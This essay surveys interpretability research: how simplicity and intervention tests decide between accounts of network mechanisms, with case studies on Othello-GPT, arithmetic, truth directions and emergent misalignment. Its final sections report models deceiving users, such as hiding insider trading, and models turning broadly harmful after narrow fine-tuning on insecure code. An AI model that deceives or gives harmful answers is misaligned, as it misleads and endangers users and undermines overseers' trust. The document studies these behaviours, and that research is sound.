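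Mingard and colleagues' measure also depends on a choice, because it compresses a function's answers in a fixed order. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answers to the binary equality task are 1001011001101001 if we list the inputs in the usual numerical order. If we list them by how many 1s they contain, the answers are 1000011111100001. The first list switches between 0 and 1 ten times and the second only four, although the function is the same. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so their main finding probably doesn't depend on the order. But when two accounts are close in length, the order or the vocabulary can easily determine which is shorter. Nobody has shown that training favours short descriptions in the same language that people use to write explanations.

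### Fifteen short circuits

The table and the three-gate circuit compute the same function, so any measure of that function's simplicity, such as Kolmogorov complexity, is the same for both. Even if researchers agreed on a measure, they couldn't use it to decide which of the two is the right account of a network. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias toward simpler functions. To learn which mechanisms training favors, one would have to measure how often it produces each mechanism for a given function.

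Measuring the length of the mechanism instead doesn't always identify a single simplest account either. Sixty circuits of three two-input gates solve the binary equality task. The gates can be wired in 15 ways, of which three compare the items in pairs and 12 take in the items one at a time, for example by comparing A1 with A2, the result with A3, and that result with A4. Each wiring works with four choices of gates, because any gate can be an XNOR or its opposite, XOR, as long as the number of XNORs is odd. Each of the 60 circuits takes about 22 bits by the counting method used earlier.

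Replacing an XNOR with an XOR only exchanges the labels "same" and "different", so the 60 circuits amount to 15 rival accounts. Three of these compute B1, and only one computes both B1 and B2. Accepting the shortest circuit for this task therefore gives no reason to credit the network with either variable. Richer items, such as letters, leave only one account, because only the circuit that compares A1 with A2 and A3 with A4 gives the right answers for them.

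The problem also arises for methods that look inside networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This holds whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

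### Two ways to add around a circle

Modular addition is a well-known case in which similar networks solve one task by different methods. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 11 = 8. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained to add in this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They found a neat algorithm based on Fourier analysis. The network represents each number *a* as a point at an angle θ_a around a circle, and combines two numbers with the identity

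cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and the matching one for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest for the correct one. It uses several circles at once, with the numbers arranged in a different order around each.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can use another algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 5 lie at 90° and 150°, so the point halfway between them lies at 120°. Doubling that angle gives 240°, the position of 8. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies at 300°, and doubling gives 600°, the same position as 240°. So both sums come out as 8, even though their midpoints are on opposite sides of the clock.

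The midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart, so the score for each answer becomes

|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

The numbers 1 and 7 are directly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which does not point to any answer. A network that uses this method needs more than one circle, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

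Both algorithms can get every sum right, but they have different intermediate variables. They also predict different levels of confidence, because only the second gives lower scores when the numbers are far apart on the circle. It isn't obvious which is simpler. If multiplication counts as one step, the first is easier to explain. But for a network whose layers mostly add vectors and apply simple nonlinear functions, averaging may well take less computation.

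Friedman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that small networks trained on modular addition use qualitatively different algorithms, contrary to what earlier findings had suggested. It undermines the assumption that, because the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is so neat, other networks must use it too, but it doesn't refute their account of the network they studied.

A table for this task would have 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and either algorithm is far simpler than that. The argument from simplicity bias probably holds only when it compares a compact account with a table. If a network has learned a task from some of the cases and gets the rest right, the compact account is more likely to be true. The bias gives little help in choosing between two compact accounts, so the researcher still has to look inside the network.

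### When two accounts count as the same

Before choosing between two compact accounts, one should check that they really differ. Sun and Toneva propose that two accounts are equivalent if any network that fits one also fits the other. By this test, a three-gate circuit is equivalent to a copy in which "same" is relabelled as "different".

The three-gate account differs from the account with separate detectors for "both pairs match" and "neither pair matches", although a single network can fit both. A network with two copies of each comparison does, as the earlier swaps showed. A network with only one copy of each fits the three-gate account but not the two-detector account, because changing a comparison for one detector also changes it for the other.

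Whether different accounts count as the same depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, then under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, so all the accounts would count as the same. Sun and Toneva's definition therefore includes the set of permitted maps.

They also developed a way to estimate whether two networks share an account without knowing what that account is. It starts by altering parts of each network that play no role in the behaviour, which creates variants that should run the same algorithm. It then checks whether a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, where closeness depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of hidden states into the other. If the two networks run the same algorithm, the answer should be yes only about half the time. The score,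 which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|,

where *n* is the number of rounds, each round makes the comparison once for each network, and *s* is the number of times the answer is yes. If every answer is yes, *s* equals 2*n* and the score is 0. If half are, the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six handwritten algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first and two count. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, and networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

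Sun and Toneva then applied the method to language models on indirect object identification, the task with two names and a gift. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for the task and that Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. Models in one family also have similar training data and design, so their hidden states could be alike for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. If the method proves reliable, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that is impractical to analyse.

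### Choosing from fewer candidates

The argument about fitting the evidence by luck is the strongest, though in a form that doesn't require any single account to be simple. Researchers see only a sample of inputs, so if they consider enough accounts, one will match that sample by chance. This can happen even though each run of a network gives a definite answer, so there is usually no noise in the ordinary sense.

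A standard result from learning theory, which Mingard and colleagues also use, puts a number on this risk. Suppose researchers list *N* accounts before seeing the data, then choose one that matches the network on all *m* randomly drawn inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted risk of being wrong, the share of all inputs on which the account fails is at most

(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

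In the equality task with ten item values, at most 2²¹⁴ accounts have a description of 214 bits, the length of the circuit. A match on 3,000 test inputs therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most about 5%. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, and for these the formula gives an upper bound of more than 200%, so a match doesn't limit the error rate.

Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on how limited the set of candidates is, and a small set can consist entirely of complicated ones. Short descriptions are safer only because there are so few of them. Suppose the researchers had instead written down just two tables in advance, each with 10,000 arbitrary entries. If one of them matched all 3,000 answers, the guaranteed error rate would be about 0.12%, much lower than for the circuit.

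Counting adjustable numbers is not a reliable substitute, although AIC, the score Sober applied to chimpanzees, uses that count. The family of curves sin(α*x*) has only one adjustable number, α, but with the right value of α it can match any pattern of yes and no answers on any number of suitably spaced points.

The choice of language matters little here, though it was a serious problem for the claim that networks are simple. Any language has at most 2²¹⁴ descriptions of 214 bits. The researchers only have to choose the language before they look at the data. If they could invent a word for "same, or 3 followed by 8" after seeing the network's mistakes, the limit of 2²¹⁴ would no longer apply.

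The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it would not have applied to the simplified bracket network on new patterns of nesting. It also covers only the kind of agreement tested, so if the tests compare outputs, it limits only errors about outputs.

Claims about mechanisms have to be tested with interventions, and the same formula applies to interchange interventions drawn at random. The earlier limit of about 1% after 300 swaps without a failure holds only if the researchers tested a single candidate. If they tried 15 circuits at each of 20 layers and reported the one that passed, there were 300 candidates, and the limit rises to about 2.9%. Getting back to 1% would take about 870 swaps without a failure. A learned alignment map counts as one candidate if the researchers train it on some swaps and test only the finished map on others. If they test many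 maps on the same held-out swaps and report the best, they have to count them all.

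## Four contested cases in trained models

The equality networks were small enough to check by hand. For larger trained models, researchers have to combine several partial tests, which don't always give the same result. They have studied four claims closely enough to show how the criteria work in practice: that a network trained on Othello moves tracks the board, that language models add numbers using a helix, that they represent whether a sentence is true, and that narrow harmful training gives them a general "misaligned persona".

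### A board recovered from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as F5, D6, C3. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training.

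The rival explanation is that the network learned surface statistics, a long list of correlations between moves. Li and colleagues ruled out the crudest version, in which the network memorises whole games. They removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and a network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. However, the network could still have learned shorter patterns that carry over to new games.

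They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. A probe that flexible might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. But on an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time, hardly better than a linear probe, so training the network must have made the board easier to extract.

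Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The table gives accuracy in per cent at four of the eight points where they read the hidden state.

| Probe | Point 0 | Point 2 | Point 4 | Point 6 |
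|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99 | 99.6 |

An occupied square is black if "the disc is mine" and "black is to move" are both true or both false. This relation is an XNOR, which no linear probe can compute from the two. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that found the empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%, as the first linear probe did. The earlier conclusion that the representation was essentially non-linear came from probing for a slightly different variable, the disc's colour instead of its ownership.

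### Editing the board

Both groups also edited the hidden states to change one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. Both groups counted an error for each illegal move the network predicted and each legal move it missed.

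| Edit | Errors per position without editing | Errors after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, boards reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The comparison used as many predictions as there were legal moves, so each wrong prediction also left out a legal move and counted as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. The unreachable boards are especially informative because the network can't have memorised which moves follow them.

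A parasite feature is a less plausible explanation here than for the carried 1 in addition, where the experiment had to connect just one property to one change in the output. Here, the directions for dozens of squares must each produce the right set of legal moves, which depends on the other discs.

But the board doesn't explain all of the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often settled on the right legal moves before the layer where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler circuits can predict moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler circuits.

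### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network can't run the short loop a person would write, which replays the game and flips discs after each move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it probably uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

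The arrangement for predicting moves was similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and 610 neurons each detected a group of patterns for one square almost perfectly. Silencing such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely changed the probabilities of other moves.

Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They also silenced the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern,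 but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is therefore specific to the pattern, but the low figure of 7.7% suggests that other mechanisms also contribute.

These findings are evidence against a single short algorithm, but not against the board as an internal variable, because many messy rules can compute the board and many others can use it. One reader of the 2024 post replied that the rules might still amount to a crisp algorithm if a short description generates them all. The rule of Othello does generate all 1,036 patterns. But the network has separate neurons for different squares, so we supply the short description, and these results don't show that the network contains it.

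### How abstract the board is

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it. One version kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for corresponding squares in the two games had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, the level expected by chance. The best rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions after their own best rotation. When a network was reading an ordinary game, applying a single rotation to its hidden states at almost any layer made it predict the right moves in the scrambled notation. Correlations between particular move names would not explain this result.

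Networks trained on games with different rules also shared a board representation across those games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Directions found for ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in this variant almost as well as directions found for the variant itself. A small circuit around layers 4 and 5 identified which game was in progress. Steering this circuit in positions that were legal in both games could change which rules the network followed.

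Simplicity adds less support than it first seems to. A linear probe for the board has 192 directions, one for each square and label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square *s* a vector *r*ₛ and each label *c* a vector *f*_c, and scored each combination by

*r*ₛᵀ*Bf*_c,

where *B* is a matrix computed from the hidden state. This probe was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and edits based on it worked almost perfectly. But a probe's choice depends only on the differences between its three scores, so two directions per square are enough. A plain linear probe written that way needs 65,536 parameters, which reduces the saving from 42% to 14%. A version with separate vectors for rows and columns used 65,670 and saved nothing.

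### Where the board account fails

The training data matter a great deal. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games by human experts, reserving a fifth of them for validation. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe had a 9.4% error rate. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one sequence but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

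*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* fine-tuned Othello networks on small new tasks. The networks tended to treat boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were different. This is compatible with the editing results if the network computes the board in its middle layers and then keeps mainly what it needs to predict the next move. But it means that a network with a variable for one task won't necessarily use it for another.

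In the most recent work, Cao and colleagues tested whether the rules themselves can be read from the activations. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves. A second detector, which needed no labels, measured how far the hidden state moves from one turn to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues left causal tests for later, so these results show only that the activations contain information about rule-breaking.

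The interventions are the decisive evidence that Othello-GPT trained on random games computes the board state and uses it to choose moves, though it also has shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly holds that a world model can be real and still explain only part of what a network does.

### Addition by heuristics or on a helix

Language models can answer 36 + 29 in one step. On the most extreme surface-pattern account, they look the answer up in a memorised table of sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues proposed a mechanism between a table and an algorithm. They used interventions to find the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic, and concluded that most of these neurons implement simple heuristics. Each neuron detects a pattern in the numbers and promotes certain answers. For example, one neuron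 might promote everything from 60 to 69 and another everything that ends in 5. Together they pick out 65 without either one computing the sum.

The researchers found such neurons for all four arithmetic operations, in models including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 70B. Some neurons with a significant causal effect didn't fit any of their categories. The researchers say these may be heuristics too abstract for people to recognise. This possibility makes the account hard to refute.

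Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, start from the representation of numbers instead. They model the hidden state for a number *a* as a linear function of

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term puts the numbers along a line and the others wind them around circles, so together they form a helix. The circle with *T* = 10 represents the last digit. On it, 36 lies at 216° and 29 at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, the same position as 180°, where every number ending in 5 lies.

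The simplicity argument for the helix is good. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so listing a separate state for each number from 0 to 99 takes 409,600 values. The helix needs nine directions, or 36,864 values, plus a formula for the positions along them.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its hidden states with points on the fitted helix. At the last position before the answer, the helix for *a* + *b* worked well, which suggests that the model had already computed the sum there. The helix also had some causal effect in all five other tasks they tried. It did worse than principal components, which assume no particular shape, in three of them: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving *x* − *a* = 0. The answer to the last is *a*, so the helix must leave out something about numbers that the model uses.

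The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 could work by reading the circle with *T* = 10, so the helix may be the variable and the heuristics may be how the neurons use it. It is still unclear how the model gets from the helices for 36 and 29 to the one for 65. It might apply trigonometric identities, as the small network for modular addition did, or combine many overlapping heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark favour the first explanation but didn't isolate the step that would prove it.

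So interventions support the claim that the models use the helix as a representation for addition, but no criterion has yet settled which algorithm they use. The shortness of an algorithm's description is a poor guide. The schoolbook method has a very short description, but the best apparent evidence that the models carry a 1, as that method requires, was a parasite feature.

### Truth and its imitations

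If language models had a variable for truth, it might reveal when they say something false. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for one without labels, called contrast-consistent search or CCS. It takes a question with two opposite answers and trains a probe to give the first a probability *p*⁺ and the second a probability *p*⁻, minimising

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

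The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second discourages the probe from giving both 50%.

Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this doesn't single out truth. If some questions end with the word "banana" and the rest with "shed", a probe can set *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every "banana" question, and the reverse for every "shed" question, with zero loss. With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments with zero loss, and only one gives every answer its true value. When the researchers added random words like these to real questions, CCS often learned to detect the words instead of whether the answers were true. This supports Herrmann and Levinstein's point that coherence alone is too weak.

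The rival explanation for probes trained on labelled sentences is different. These probes may detect familiar pairings rather than truth. Such a probe would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" correctly, because only the true sentence pairs the city with its own country. It would get "Paris is not in France" wrong, because the pairing is familiar but the sentence is false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

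*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the failure depends on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. The chance of ranking a random true one above a random false one was about 0, where guessing would give 0.5. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones.

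One would expect a complete reversal from a probe that reads familiar pairings, whereas a probe with no relevant information would score near 0.5. To determine whether a sentence is true, a network has to combine whether the pairing is familiar with whether the sentence contains a "not", because the sentence is true if exactly one of these holds. This is an XOR, which a linear probe can't itself compute from those two features. The results suggest that the models complete this step only in their middle layers.

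### Two directions for truth

*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger and colleagues, gives a simple model of both outcomes. It describes the part of a hidden state that concerns truth as

τ*t*_G + τ*pt*_P,

where τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction *t*_G carries truth in general, and *t*_P carries a signal that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on plain sentences can't separate the two, so it learns something like their sum. If the two directions are perpendicular and have lengths *g* and *q*, its reading is

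τ(*g*² + *q*²) for plain sentences and τ(*g*² − *q*²) for negated ones.

The probe generalises if *g* is larger than *q*, and reverses if *q* is larger. Training on both kinds of sentence removes the ambiguity.

Two directions are a much shorter description than a list of cues for every subject, but they don't replace the list entirely. Bürger and colleagues also found signs of features that correlate with truth only within single topics. Directions learned without examples of "and" generalised less well to sentences that combine claims with "and" or "or", and adding such examples restored performance on other topics.

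The results also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared directions for plain and negated sentences in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found them more consistent in more capable models. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose objection may have been right about the models they tested. Probes are less reliable on conversations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes generalized well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase at the end helped considerably, so the probes' performance had depended on where they read the hidden state.

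Marks and Tegmark provided causal evidence in 2023 by showing that adding a truth direction to the hidden states of Llama 2 could make it label false statements as true, and subtracting the direction could do the reverse. But the prompts asked the model to label statements, so a change in its readiness to answer "true" could explain the results without a variable for truth. Tests in which the model isn't asked about truth would be more informative.

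A model can repeat a falsehood it has learned without deceiving anyone, so deception requires more than a false statement. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on examples of honest and dishonest responses, then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as hiding insider trading. The probes scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one at least 96% of the time, but the researchers judged them not yet good enough to be a robust defence. The probes may also be detecting an intention to deceive, or just a story about deception, rather than a mismatch between a sentence and what the model represents as true.

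Most of the evidence in this case comes from testing whether probes generalise. Many early probes failed on negated sentences, which ruled out truth as the variable they were reading. Success on negated sentences supports a variable close to truth for simple facts in the middle layers of capable models. The evidence doesn't yet show a single direction that works for every subject and that the model relies on when it writes. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief include both requirements, under the names uniformity and use.

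### A general persona after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that fine-tuning increases a single variable, often called a misaligned persona, which affects answers on every subject. A rival explanation is that training changes many separate responses, and the change spreads to other prompts only to the extent that they resemble the training examples.

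Researchers at OpenAI looked for the variable by comparing sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, active on text by morally questionable characters, had become much more active. Increasing it made the original model give harmful answers, and reducing it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in a smaller model by taking the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless answers. Removing that direction also greatly reduced harmful answers in versions of the model fine-tuned on other harmful datasets. This is stronger evidence than steering alone, because adding any of many directions can make a model behave badly, but removing one helps only if the model was relying on it.

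The same group asked why training doesn't produce a model that gives bad advice on only one subject. They obtained such a narrow solution for medical advice by penalizing changes to the model's answers on other subjects. But the general solution was more efficient, meaning it fitted the training data better for weight changes of the same size. It was also more stable, since random changes to the weights damaged it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards the general one.

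Those results are the most direct use of simplicity in the four cases. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice if the question is medical", and the measurements suggest that it is also easier for the network to implement. Those measurements don't depend on which rule is easier for people to state, as a count of bits in English would. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for alternatives and found no strong run that kept the model better behaved on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well.

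Other results from Zhang and colleagues fit the rival account at least as well. The model was more misaligned on some questions than others, and its activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training and test prompts more similarly when those activations were more alike to begin with. A single persona could produce this pattern if some questions trigger it more easily than others, but so could a change that spreads more strongly to prompts that resemble the training prompts.

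*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. It reproduced emergent misalignment, and a few well-behaved examples then seemed to remove it almost at once. But much of that quick recovery depended on the length of the responses in the two datasets. After the researchers made the lengths similar while keeping the meaning, the model could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The study found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and concludes that surface properties of the data may explain part of the effect.

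Removing a direction has therefore given good evidence of a shared cause in some fine-tuned models, and the comparison of solutions gives a plausible reason why training would favour one. These tests don't show that the cause is a persona, because a direction for harmful content or a careless tone could also pass them. A better experiment would match the datasets for length and style, find the direction in one model, and check whether removing it from the others stops harmful answers but still lets them portray villains harmlessly.
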